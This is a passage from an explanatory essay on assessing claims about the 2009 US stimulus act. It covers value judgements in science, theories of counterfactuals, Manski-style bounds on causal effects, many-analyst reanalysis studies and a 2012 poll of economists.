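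A better response is to question whether understanding a claim requires so much. Ann and Raj both seem to understand "worth it", though they apply different standards. Piazza considers separating the rules that give a word its meaning from further standards for applying it. He objects that it is a factual matter whether a further standard is a reliable sign of the truth, so someone who gets it wrong is still mistaken or ignorant. That is plausible for dark clouds as a sign of rain, because people can check whether it rained, but Ann and Raj have no similar way to check a weighing rule.

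### Whether the facts are free of values

The household example separates facts from values because it stipulates the facts. In practice, somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to treat a claim as a fact. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide this without making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, and how sure we need to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

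Suppose an official thinks that a proposed stimulus has probability p of lowering unemployment. Let a be the harm of relying on the stimulus if it does not work, and b the harm of rejecting it if it would have worked. Relying on it has the lower expected harm if (1 − p)a < pb, which means that

p > a / (a + b).

If rejecting a stimulus that works is four times as bad as relying on one that fails, a probability of success above 20% is enough to justify relying on it. If relying on one that fails is four times as bad, the probability has to be above 80%. Two officials who both put the probability at 60% could therefore make opposite decisions without disagreeing about the evidence.

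Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The Congressional Budget Office did something similar when it published a range of effects instead of one number. But Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that somebody still has to decide that the evidence for a probability of 60% is good enough to report. Values also affect what people measure. The official American unemployment rate leaves out people who want a job but have given up looking, so someone who cares most about them may prefer another figure.

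This does not make the unemployment claim itself a value judgement. The consequences of error affect when an official should act as if a stimulus works, but not whether it works. They do show a limit of the cognitive command test, which makes an exception for disagreements that arise because people demand different amounts of evidence. Two economists may demand different amounts because they fear different mistakes, so their values can lead them to disagree even on a question that passes the test.

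### Stating the weights

An evaluator can often give a useful verdict without deciding which account of values is right. Ann and Raj can both accept that the household policy is worth it if a poorer household's dollar counts less than twice as much as a richer household's, because this follows from the figures by arithmetic. This conditional verdict identifies exactly what they disagree about and lets other people apply their own weights. Sometimes the arithmetic also shows that the disagreement does not affect the verdict. If each poorer household lost only $100, the policy would pass under both rules, much as a vague claim can be true on every reasonable way of making it precise.

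*TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for political arguments. Its system keeps an argument's premises fixed and uses a language model to judge the argument according to profiles of six worldviews, including libertarian and communist ones. To check the profiles, three philosophy students rated how important 16 dimensions were to each worldview. Their ratings correlated only modestly with the system's scores (r = 0.33), and in 39% of cases the two differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale. Everyone in the study described themselves as politically centrist, so no libertarian or communist checked the profile of their own views. *TruthSplit* also did not test whether the system's reasoning was correct. A verdict of "right, given libertarian values" can be wrong because the reasoning is bad or because libertarians do not hold those values.

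Ann also cannot decide whether to support the policy from a conditional verdict alone. "The policy is worth it if losses to poorer households are given no weight" is equally true, but most people would object to that weighting even if the arithmetic were accurate. A government can choose weights by a vote, but they may not be the right ones. Even with agreed weights, nobody could apply them to the stimulus without estimating what would have happened to jobs and output if Congress had not passed it.

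## Claims about what would have happened otherwise

The unemployment claim is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Philosophers disagree about what makes counterfactuals true, while statisticians mostly set that question aside and ask how far data can narrow down what would have happened.

### Causes of single events

Researchers can support the general claim that smoking causes cancer by comparing many smokers with many non-smokers. A claim about the cause of one event is harder to spell out. Suppose a window shatters just after Suzy throws a rock at it and Billy, standing nearby, ties his shoes. Timing alone does not explain why we blame Suzy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the natural explanation that the window would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown the rock, but would have shattered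 even if Billy had not tied his shoes. The philosopher David Lewis developed this idea, which goes back to David Hume, into a theory. In its simplest form, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first.

Most philosophers now think this theory needs refining. If Billy had been waiting to throw a rock in case Suzy missed, the window would have broken even without her throw, yet Suzy still broke it. Similarly, the act might have saved jobs that the Federal Reserve would have saved if Congress had done nothing. This problem does not affect the unemployment claim, which is a counterfactual on any theory of causation because it compares the actual rate with what it would otherwise have been.

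Counterfactuals also depend on background facts that speakers rarely mention. Someone who says "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room. They cannot assume every actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that it is hard to say which facts to assume. Choosing those that would still have been true if the match had been struck explains one counterfactual using others.

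### The nearest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed the best-known solution in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Stalnaker counts "if A, then C" as true if and only if C is true in the world most similar to ours in which A is true. Lewis counts it as true if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is not. Both also count it as true if A is impossible.

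Whether such a claim is true then depends on what counts as similar. Kit Fine raised the problem in 1975 by imagining a button that President Nixon could have pressed to launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. Likewise, a world without the stimulus act in which unemployment still comes to 9.6% is more like ours than one in which it reaches 11%. If overall similarity decided whether these claims were true, hardly any policy would have made a difference.

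Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of what matters to similarity:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep as much of history as possible exactly the same.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance in particular facts.

On this ranking, the nearest worlds without the act match ours until shortly before Congress voted. Then something small changes, perhaps a few senators' minds, and events follow the usual laws from there. A world no longer counts as nearer because its unemployment ends up close to 9.6%. Economists do something similar when they start a model of the economy in early 2009 and run it without the act.

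The ranking does not handle every case. Suppose you decline to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won, but this holds fixed how the coin landed, which happened after you could have bet. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases. Anyone judging the stimulus has to decide whether to hold fixed the Greek debt crisis of 2010, which also came after the vote. It seems right to do so, since the act presumably had no effect on the crisis, but that judgement relies on a view about what the act affected.

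### Whether one of two opposites must be true

Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one nearest world. In that world C is either true or not, so either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" must be true. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Lewis rejected it because he thought several worlds could tie for nearest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives his example, which he took from W. V. Quine. The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. It seems wrong to say that Bizet would have been Italian if they had been compatriots, and just as wrong to say that he would not have been. Lewis counts both claims as false.

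Stalnaker replied that the example shows only that "similar" is vague. If the word is made precise in one way, both men are Italian in the nearest world, and if it is made precise in another, both are French. So each answer is indeterminate, but one or the other holds however the word is made precise.

Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support. Someone who denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom seems to be warning that you would die. Judgments about probability also support him. Most people give a 50% probability to the claim that a fair coin nobody ever tossed would have landed heads if tossed, and the same to the claim that it would have landed tails. The two claims cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is 100%, which is hard to explain if both could be false.

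The dispute affects what people can mean by the size of the act's effect. The act lowered unemployment by more than one point if the rate would have been above 10.6% without it. Suppose the rate is above 10.6% in some of the nearest worlds and below it in others. Lewis would say that "the rate would have been above 10.6%" and "the rate would not have been above 10.6%" are both false. Stalnaker would call both indeterminate. Neither view gives the act an effect of one definite size, so a realist who thinks it had one needs a reason to believe that the nearest worlds do not differ in this way. The same choice between "false" and "indeterminate" arises for Dummett's Jones if nothing about him settled how he would have faced danger.

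### Hájek's argument from chance

In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Alan Hájek argues that most counterfactuals are false, including those people assert every day. He borrows a story from Stalnaker in which Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads, Tweedledum is sure it landed tails, and one of them is right. In another version, the thief takes the coin before they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker was inclined to say that neither is right. Hájek says both are wrong, because nothing settles how the coin would have landed. If something did, the toss would not have been a matter of chance.

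Someone might reply that "it would have landed heads" is true if heads was likely enough. Hájek tests this idea with a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads.

1. Suppose that whatever would have had a chance of at least 0.999999 would have happened.
2. Then if someone had tossed the coin 100 million times, the first toss would have landed heads, and so would the second, and so on for every toss.
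3. So all 100 million tosses would have landed heads.
4. But the chance of this is 0.999999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, so the chance of at least one tail is well above 0.999999.
5. By the supposition in line 1, at least one toss would have landed tails, which contradicts line 3.

A higher threshold does not help, because we can always imagine a more biased coin and more tosses. Hájek therefore requires that, if A had been true, C would have had no chance of failing. Hardly any everyday claim about what would have happened meets this requirement. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that a person who jumps will not come down. So if I had jumped, I might not have come down, and Hájek thinks it follows that "I would have come down" is false. He thinks determinism would not help much either, because "if I had jumped" does not specify the jump precisely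 enough for the laws to fix the result.

This argument does not need quantum mechanics to apply to the stimulus. Without the act, house prices might have recovered early or firms might have started hiring sooner, and unemployment might have been 9.5%. On Hájek's view, it is therefore false that the rate would have been above 9.6%, and also false that it would have been 9.6% or lower. Bivens and Reynolds would then both be wrong about the end of 2010, whatever economists discover about public spending.

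### Replies to Hájek

Lewis ignored freak events because he thought that a remarkable coincidence makes a world less similar to ours, so the nearest worlds in which I jump do not include any where I fail to come down. Hájek objects that, by the same reasoning, people would never get all heads in a series of 100 coin tosses, however many times they repeated the series. A long history with no remarkable coincidences would itself be remarkable. Even if Lewis is right about jumping, his answer does not help with unemployment, because an early recovery would not be a freak event.

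Karen Lewis argues that when people talk about what would have happened, the context excludes remote possibilities as irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her critics leave her two unattractive options: she can deny that the remote event would have had any chance of happening, which conflicts with physics, or accept that it would have had a chance but deny that it might have happened. Her view also seems to suit dropped plates better than economic policy, since economists arguing about 2010 regard an early recovery as a possibility they should discuss.

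Stefánsson (2017) suggests in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* that unobservable basic facts about what would have happened make counterfactuals true. If there is such a fact about the coin that nobody tossed, either Tweedledee or Tweedledum is right after all. Hájek rejects these basic facts in *Contra counterfactism*. Such facts would give the unemployment claim a truth value, but an evaluator could not use them to find out whether the claim is true. Anyone who shares Dummett's doubts about undetectable truth also has a reason to distrust them.

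Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, compares counterfactuals to claims about the future. Before a toss, "the coin will land heads" is not false just because the coin might land tails. He thinks chance likewise makes most counterfactuals unsettled, not false. He also shows that the principles behind Hájek's argument, with some modest further assumptions, lead to absurd results. For example, they can imply that an untossed coin could not have had both some chance of landing heads and some chance of landing tails. Hájek distinguishes the two cases because time eventually settles a claim about the future but never settles how an untossed coin would have landed. But this does not show that "the coin would have landed heads" is false, and Kocurek's view fits better with the common judgement that this claim has a 50% chance of being true.

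### From "would" to probabilities

Hájek does not want people to stop using counterfactuals. He thinks "if I had jumped, I would have come down" is close enough, for most purposes, to the truth that I would very probably have come down. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* gives a rule for claims about probability. "If A had happened, C would have had probability p" is true if and only if the chance of C given A was p at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A would have happened. On his view, a plain "would" requires a probability of 1.

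Suppose that just before Congress voted, the real chances for the unemployment rate at the end of 2010 were these:

| Rate at the end of 2010 | Chance without the act | Chance with the act |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% | 10% | 30% |
| 9.6% | 20% | 40% |
| 10.6% | 40% | 20% |
| 11.6% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected rate | 10.5% | 9.7% |

The expected rate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their chances. In this example, there was a 70% chance that the rate would have been above 9.6% without the act, and the act lowered the expected rate by 0.8 percentage points. Both claims can be true even if there is no fact about which rate the country would have had without the act.

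However, they do not mean the same thing as the original claim. The actual rate of 9.6% was 0.9 points below the expected rate without the act, but 0.1 points of that difference was luck, because the expected rate with the act was 9.7%. If the economy was unlucky, an act could even lower the expected rate and still leave unemployment higher than it would have been without the act. The change in the expected rate is usually the better measure of whether Congress made a good decision, since Congress could affect the chances but not the luck.

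### Alternatives to the stimulus

None of this is much use until someone says what would have replaced the act. "Without the stimulus" could mean at least three things:

1. Congress passes nothing, and the Federal Reserve and the states respond as best they can.
2. Congress passes a much smaller act. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic*, forecasters at the Federal Reserve were probably assuming a package of about $300 billion in December 2008, compared with the roughly $800 billion that Congress approved.
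3. Congress cuts tax rates instead. Dubay, Campbell and Winfree, in *Economic Stimulus Pushed by Flawed Jobs Analysis*, argued for the Heritage Foundation that this would create millions of jobs and cost less.

Suppose the act lowered unemployment by 1.6 points compared with passing nothing, and that an act's effect is proportional to its size. The smaller act, at three-eighths the size, would have lowered unemployment by 0.6 points, so the real act lowered it by only 1.0 point more. The claim "The act lowered unemployment by more than 1.2 points" is then true if the alternative is passing nothing, but false if it is the smaller act. If tax cuts would have created more jobs than the act did, even "The act lowered unemployment" is false when the alternative is tax cuts.

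Loose wording can also commit speakers to more than they intend. *Unspecific antecedents* gives the example "if Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction", which seems to imply that red wine would cause one. Similarly, "if Congress had not passed the act, unemployment would have been higher" may seem to imply that unemployment would have been higher even if Congress had passed a better act, though few defenders of the stimulus mean that. The inference is not always valid. It can be true that if Spain had joined either side in the Second World War, it would have joined the Axis, but it does not follow that Spain would have joined the Axis if it had joined the Allies. Still, an evaluator should not have to guess which alternative a speaker means.

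Another mistake is to change too much history. To judge what the act did, we have to keep the slump as it was in early 2009 and change only how Congress responded. Someone might say instead that Congress would have rejected the act only if the slump had been milder, and that unemployment would then have been lower. That could be true, but it doesn't tell us how the act affected unemployment.

### The forecast of January 2009

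In January 2009, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, economists working for the incoming administration, forecast that unemployment at the end of 2010 would be about 7.0% with a recovery package of about $775 billion and 8.8% without it. The actual rate was 9.6%. A chart in the Senate Finance Committee's *Unemployment* (2010) shows that the rate peaked at 10.1%, higher than they had forecast even without the package.

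Critics used this as evidence that the act had failed. The day before the forecast's first anniversary, the House Ways and Means Committee's *As Romer/Bernstein Report Reaches Its First Birthday* (2010) pointed to an unemployment rate of 10% and argued that the law had not delivered what the administration promised. But the forecast had two parts:

rate with the act = rate without the act + effect of the act

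Romer and Bernstein put 8.8% and −1.8 points on the right-hand side, which gives 7.0%. The real left-hand side was 9.6%, so at least one of their numbers was wrong. The error could have been in either, as the table shows:

| Effect of the act | Rate without the act | Error in the 8.8% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| −1.8 points | 11.4% | 2.6 points too low |
| −0.5 points | 10.1% | 1.3 points too low |
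| None | 9.6% | 0.8 points too low |
| +2.0 points | 7.6% | 1.2 points too high |

Every row is consistent with the actual rate of 9.6%. In the first row, Romer and Bernstein were exactly right about the act's effect but badly wrong about the recession. The third row is a problem for critics who say that the act did nothing. If it did nothing, the rate without it would also have been 9.6%, so the forecast of 8.8% was too optimistic. Critics who accept this cannot use the forecast to show what would have happened without the act. Anyone who trusts the 8.8% has to conclude that the act raised unemployment by 0.8 percentage points.

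There was good reason at the time to doubt the 8.8%. Romer and Bernstein noted that some private forecasters expected unemployment to reach 11% if the government did nothing. Had they started from 11% and kept the same effect, they would have forecast 9.2%, fairly close to the actual rate. The Economic Policy Institute expected more than 10% without a package and about three points less with one, so it also forecast around 7%. The two forecasts missed by about the same amount, even though the Institute's estimate of the effect was more than a point larger, so we can't tell from the size of the miss which estimate was better.

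The failed forecast is still a reason to trust the forecasters less, including about the act's effect. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Estimates of Job Creation from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* later used Romer and Bernstein's method to estimate how many jobs the act would create, so it was not an independent check. Two weeks before the act became law, the Joint Economic Committee's *Romer and Bernstein Analysis of Stimulus Effects* (2009) objected that their analysis "provides no useful standard against which to measure results of stimulus", but in 2011 the committee's Republicans measured the act against the forecast.

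### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the rate with the act and the rate without it "potential outcomes". Holland pointed out that nobody can observe both for the same country. Writing the unobserved rate as a number assumes there is a definite answer to what would have happened, which is close to Stalnaker's view. Someone who agrees with Hájek can use an expected rate instead. Either way, "without the act" has to mean one particular alternative.

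When there are many cases, researchers can ask about the average effect, which is the average outcome if every case had the treatment minus the average if none did. Suppose 40 of 100 regions adopt a jobs policy, and 30 of those 40 gain jobs. Of the 60 that do not adopt it, 36 gain jobs. Each region's outcome counts as 1 if it gains jobs and 0 if it does not, and we assume that what one region does has no effect on the others.

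Of the 40 regions that adopted the policy, 30 (75%) gained jobs, compared with 36 of the 60 (60%) that did not adopt it. This difference of 15 percentage points may not be the policy's effect, because the regions that adopted it may have differed from the others to begin with. In work that began around 1990, the economist Charles Manski asked what researchers could conclude if they assumed nothing about the missing outcomes.

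If all 100 regions had adopted the policy, the 30 adopters that gained jobs would still have gained them. Anywhere from none to all of the 60 regions that did not adopt it might also have gained jobs. The share of regions gaining jobs would therefore have been between 30/100 = 0.30 and 90/100 = 0.90.

If no region had adopted it, the 36 non-adopters that gained jobs would still have gained them, and anywhere from none to all of the 40 adopters might have gained jobs too. The share of regions gaining jobs would have been between 36/100 = 0.36 and 76/100 = 0.76.

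The average effect is smallest if the first share is as low as possible and the second as high as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

lowest: 0.30 − 0.76 = −0.46

highest: 0.90 − 0.36 = +0.54

Before seeing any data, we knew only that the effect was between −1 and +1. The data cut that range in half, but we still cannot tell whether the policy helped. Bounds calculated this way always include zero, because each region might have had the same outcome either way. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range, since a million regions with the same proportions would give the same bounds.

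### What one assumption adds

To narrow the range, researchers must assume something about the missing outcomes. Governments often spend more where the economy is weak, so suppose that the regions that adopted the policy were no more likely to gain jobs than the others, with or without it. Then at least 75% of the 60 non-adopters, or 45 regions, would have gained jobs with the policy, and at most 60% of the 40 adopters, or 24, would have gained jobs without it. If every region had adopted the policy, at least 30 + 45 = 75 would have gained jobs, and if none had, at most 36 + 24 = 60 would have. So the average effect is at least 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

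Other assumptions give different ranges:

| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.46 | +0.54 |
| The policy never stops a region from gaining jobs | 0 | +0.54 |
| Adopters had no better prospects than the others | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Adopters had no worse prospects than the others | −0.46 | +0.15 |
| Adopters had the same prospects as the others | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Two economists could agree on every figure for the 100 regions and still report ranges that overlap only at 0.15, because one thinks struggling regions adopted the policy and the other thinks thriving ones did. The assumption in the last row needs an argument unless a lottery decided which regions adopted the policy. A lottery would make the assumption reasonable, at least for a very large number of regions.

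Manski's main complaint about policy research is that economists and government agencies often report one confident number when their evidence supports only a range. Stronger assumptions give more exact but less believable conclusions, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He has criticised the Congressional Budget Office for giving Congress single figures for the future cost of complicated bills. The office did give ranges in its reports on the stimulus, though these also depended on its choice of economic models.

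### Effects that are well defined but not identified

A quantity is identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would fix its value. In the example of the 100 regions, the average effect is not identified unless researchers assume something about the regions' prospects. But if every region has two definite potential outcomes, the average effect still has an exact value, and if that value is 0.20, anyone who believes it is 0.20 is right. The wide range, from −0.46 to +0.54, therefore does not mean that the policy had no definite effect or that the effect itself was spread across those values.

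The opposite mistake is to assume that an effect is well defined because someone has estimated it. An economist can get an exact figure for the effect of the stimulus from a model without deciding whether the alternative was no stimulus or a smaller one. The figure will look the same in either case, and two economists who seem to disagree may have compared the stimulus with different alternatives.

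Even with a clear alternative, the data alone show little about the effect of the stimulus. An unemployment rate has to be between 0% and 100%, and the actual rate at the end of 2010 was 9.6%, so without further assumptions the effect was somewhere between −90.4 and +9.6 percentage points. Economists don't take most of that range seriously, because they know a good deal about how economies behave. But an economist who says that the stimulus lowered unemployment by one point should explain which assumptions rule out the other values, and why those assumptions are plausible for the United States in 2010.

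## How far data and experts agree on an answer

Besides making assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, economists have to decide which people to include, how to measure the outcome and which statistical model to fit. Another careful economist might make each of these choices differently. To learn how much the choices matter, researchers have begun giving many analysts the same data and question.

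### A hundred studies, analysed again

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They recruited 457 analysts, who produced 504 reanalyses, at least five for almost every study. Each analyst received the original paper and its data, analysed the data as they thought best, and drew a single conclusion about the claim. Each then produced one statistical result to compare with the original result.

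To compare results measured in different units, the organisers converted them to Cohen's d, which for two groups is

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individuals within the groups vary. Suppose people who took a training course earn $31,000 a year on average, similar people who did not earn $30,000, and the standard deviation is $10,000. Then d is 0.1. Aczel and colleagues counted two results as the same if their values of d were within 0.05 of each other, which here means any gain from $500 to $1,500. Of the 396 reanalysed effects they could compare with an original, only 34% were that close. A tolerance four times as wide raised the share to 57%, but in this example it would count a loss of $900 as the same result as a gain of $1,000.

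The analysts agreed more about conclusions than about effect sizes. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive result in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. Every analyst backed the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, though a single dissenter was enough to keep a study out of that count. More than half of the analysts backed it in 80 studies.

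The true level of agreement could be lower, because the analysts had read the original papers, which may have influenced their choices, and the organisers had dropped any study whose published result they tried and failed to reproduce. It could also be higher, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new.

### Rerunning a study and redoing it

In the same issue of *Nature*, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) covered 110 recent articles from leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. Using the original materials, small teams reproduced the published results for about 85% of the claims. The teams then changed something in the analysis that a reasonable researcher might have done differently, and 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction.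 By convention, an estimate is significant if one at least as far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

How often an estimate survived depended on what the team changed. When they changed the control variables (the other factors an analysis adjusts for), 78% of estimates survived. When they changed which observations to include, 64% did. When they changed how the study measured its outcome, for example by sorting people into income bands instead of using their exact incomes, 45% did. The 45% figure comes from just 96 estimates, all in economics.

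The percentages in the two papers are easy to confuse:

| Result | Source | What the researchers did | What counted as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Brodeur and colleagues | Reran the original analysis | Getting the published result |
| 72% | Brodeur and colleagues | Changed part of the original analysis | A significant estimate staying significant in the same direction |
| 74% | Aczel and colleagues | Analysed the data afresh | An analyst drawing the original conclusion |
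| 34% | Aczel and colleagues | Analysed the data afresh | An effect within 0.05 of the original |

The 85% is little evidence that the claims are true, because rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer. The 72% is a share of estimates, so it isn't directly comparable to the 74%, which is a share of people's judgements. An estimate can also lose its significance while hardly changing, if the chance of getting it without a real effect rises from 4% to 6%. The median effect in the reanalyses by Brodeur and colleagues was 99% of the published size. On its own, the 28% of significant estimates that failed to hold up could easily make the changes seem much larger than they were.

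### When analysts answer different questions

Analysts can differ because they understand the question differently. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the analytical decisions the organisers recorded explained very little of the variation.

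The teams also reached different conclusions. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) counts 89 conclusions, of which 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it.

They were replying to Engzell (2023), who argued in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data included different measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, in areas such as health care, pensions and housing. If immigration reduced support for public housing but did not change support for pensions, two teams could report different effects and both be right. Engzell also noted that most estimates were close to zero, as in the earlier study that the project started from.

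Breznau and Rinke answered that the variation remained after they adjusted for the measures each team used. They added that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the total variance, enough to produce broad disagreement in the conclusions. But nearly 89% of the variance was among estimates by the same team, so much of the spread came from individual teams trying several models, which researchers commonly do and report in a single paper. Engzell's objection seems right about a good part of the spread in the estimates, though it does not explain why the teams drew such different conclusions from them.

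Answers to one survey question can be mistaken for answers to another. Outside the Beltway's *The Stimulus Didn't Help* reported on a poll of 68 economists who worked for private companies. About 73% said the stimulus act had made no difference to employment at their own company. This is compatible with the unemployment claim. If the act raised national employment by 1%, companies with 50 employees would have gained half a job on average, and many would have gained none.

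### When the evidence is weak

Analysts who understand a question the same way can still disagree if the evidence does not settle it. In an experiment, researchers decide who gets a treatment, often by lottery, so an analyst can learn much by comparing the groups' average outcomes. In an observational study, people or governments make that choice themselves, and the analyst must work out how the treated group already differed from the untreated one. Aczel and colleagues found that all the analysts supported the original claim in nearly half of the experimental studies but in fewer than a third of the observational ones. Studies of the stimulus are observational, so their conclusions are likely to vary more from one analyst to another than those of experiments.

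Larger samples did not make results more likely to match. The studies behind matching and non-matching results had almost the same range of sample sizes. We would expect this if analysts differ mainly in their assumptions, because when an effect is not identified, more data of the same kind cannot show whose assumptions are right.

Expertise did not produce more agreement either. Analysts who rated their statistical skills more highly were no more likely to match the original results, although few rated themselves low, so the comparison provides little evidence about beginners. Other researchers checked a subset of the analyses, and the analyses they judged high quality agreed with the original conclusions slightly less often than the ones they judged medium quality. Brodeur and colleagues likewise found that more experienced teams reported lower robustness, perhaps because they were better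 at spotting a study's weak points. Skilled analysts can often think of more ways to handle a dataset defensibly than novices can, so we have no reason to expect skill alone to produce agreement when the evidence is weak.

### When someone makes a mistake

Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tried to find out where in the work economists' results diverge. They asked 146 teams to estimate how a US immigration programme, Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, affected the chance that eligible people worked full time. The programme gives some immigrants who came to the country as children permission to work and temporary protection from deportation. Every team did the job three times, with less freedom each time. This table gives all teams equal weight, with effects in percentage points:

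| What the organisers fixed | Middle half of estimates | Median estimate | Middle half of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the data source | 1.4 to 5.1 | 3.0 | 61,600 to 356,787 |
| Also which groups to compare | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.2 | 18,981 to 48,125 |
| Also the cleaning of the data | 3.1 to 5.8 | 5.0 | 17,379 to 17,382 |

Telling the teams which groups to compare did not bring their estimates closer together, and the organisers blame this largely on teams that did not follow the instructions exactly. A team that followed them should have ended up with about the same sample as in the cleaned data, roughly 17,400 people. Yet at least three-quarters of the teams had a larger sample, and some used millions of people. These are mostly mistakes in carrying out instructions that every team was given, and the final estimates alone would not have revealed them.

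The estimates moved closer together once the organisers supplied cleaned data, although the fall in their variance was not statistically significant. The median also rose from 3.2 points to 5.0. If the organisers cleaned the data correctly, the typical team had been underestimating the effect. But if they made a mistake, nearly all the teams used the faulty data and agreed more closely on a wrong number.

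Mistakes are common in published work too. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles they examined. Many did not affect the conclusions, but some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a mislabeled variable for who received the treatment. The true proportion is probably higher, since many authors did not share their raw data. Researchers can correct coding errors by checking the code, without collecting the new data that weak evidence would require.

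### Whether politics affects the estimates

When several analyses are defensible, researchers may prefer the one that suits their politics. The organisers of the immigration project asked the teams, before they analysed the data, whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared these answers with the 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams. On average, teams that favoured immigration estimated that it slightly raised support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it estimated that it slightly lowered it.

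The gap was small, at 0.033 on the scale they used, but it grew to 0.085 when they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size. About two-thirds of the larger gap came from how the teams combined five decisions, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by each year's net arrivals. Reviewers who could not see the results also rated the designs of both pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams lower than those of moderate teams.

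Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reanalysed the data and argued that the effect depends on a coding error. They said Borjas and Breznau's classification of disciplines effectively removed 80 estimates by four teams that did not fit the hypothesis. With those estimates restored, the effect was no longer significant. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two closely related models.

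Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no coding error and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions. In their original paper they had tried 883 models and found an effect in 88% of them, using a looser 10% threshold for significance. Both sides ran many models on the same data, and each found that a large majority of its own models supported its view.

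Borjas and Breznau had a reason to adjust for discipline, since a researcher's training could affect both their politics and their methods. But only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, and an effect that depends on how to classify four teams is weak evidence of bias. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) found separate evidence in published economics. They predicted economists' political views, and those they classed as liberal tended to publish estimates more favourable to government intervention, on subjects including the minimum wage. They could not rule out every other explanation for the pattern.

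### Two votes on the stimulus

In early 2012 the Kent A. Clark Center for Global Markets put both claims about the stimulus to its panel of 41 economists. The shares below include the five who did not answer, and the columns add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.

| Response | Unemployment claim | Worth claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 80% | 46% |
| Uncertain | 2% | 27% |
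| Disagree or strongly disagree | 4% | 12% |
| No opinion | 0% | 2% |
| Did not answer | 12% | 12% |

ThinkAdvisor's *The Stimulus Three Years On* (2012) described the panel as "voting its approval" of the stimulus. That fairly describes the vote on unemployment, where 33 of the 36 economists who answered agreed. But only 19 agreed that the benefits would exceed the costs. Most of the difference came from economists who were uncertain about this, and few disagreed.

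The near-unanimous vote is less informative than it looks, because the unemployment claim doesn't specify the size of the effect. It would be true even if the act had lowered the rate by only a hundredth of a point. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth called it "an incredibly low bar". His colleague Luigi Zingales thought the money given to the states had at least stopped them from firing employees, but wrote that he did not know the size of the overall effect. Two economists could both agree with the claim even if one put the reduction at 0.3 points and the other at 1.9.

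In their comments on the worth claim, economists raised different concerns. Edward Lazear of Stanford thought that the growth of government would outweigh even high estimates of the benefits. William Nordhaus of Yale was unsure how Congress would pay off the extra debt. Bengt Holmström of MIT guessed that the programme was marginally beneficial but thought the feedback effects too complicated to calculate. Better data on jobs in 2010 would have done little to help the three agree.

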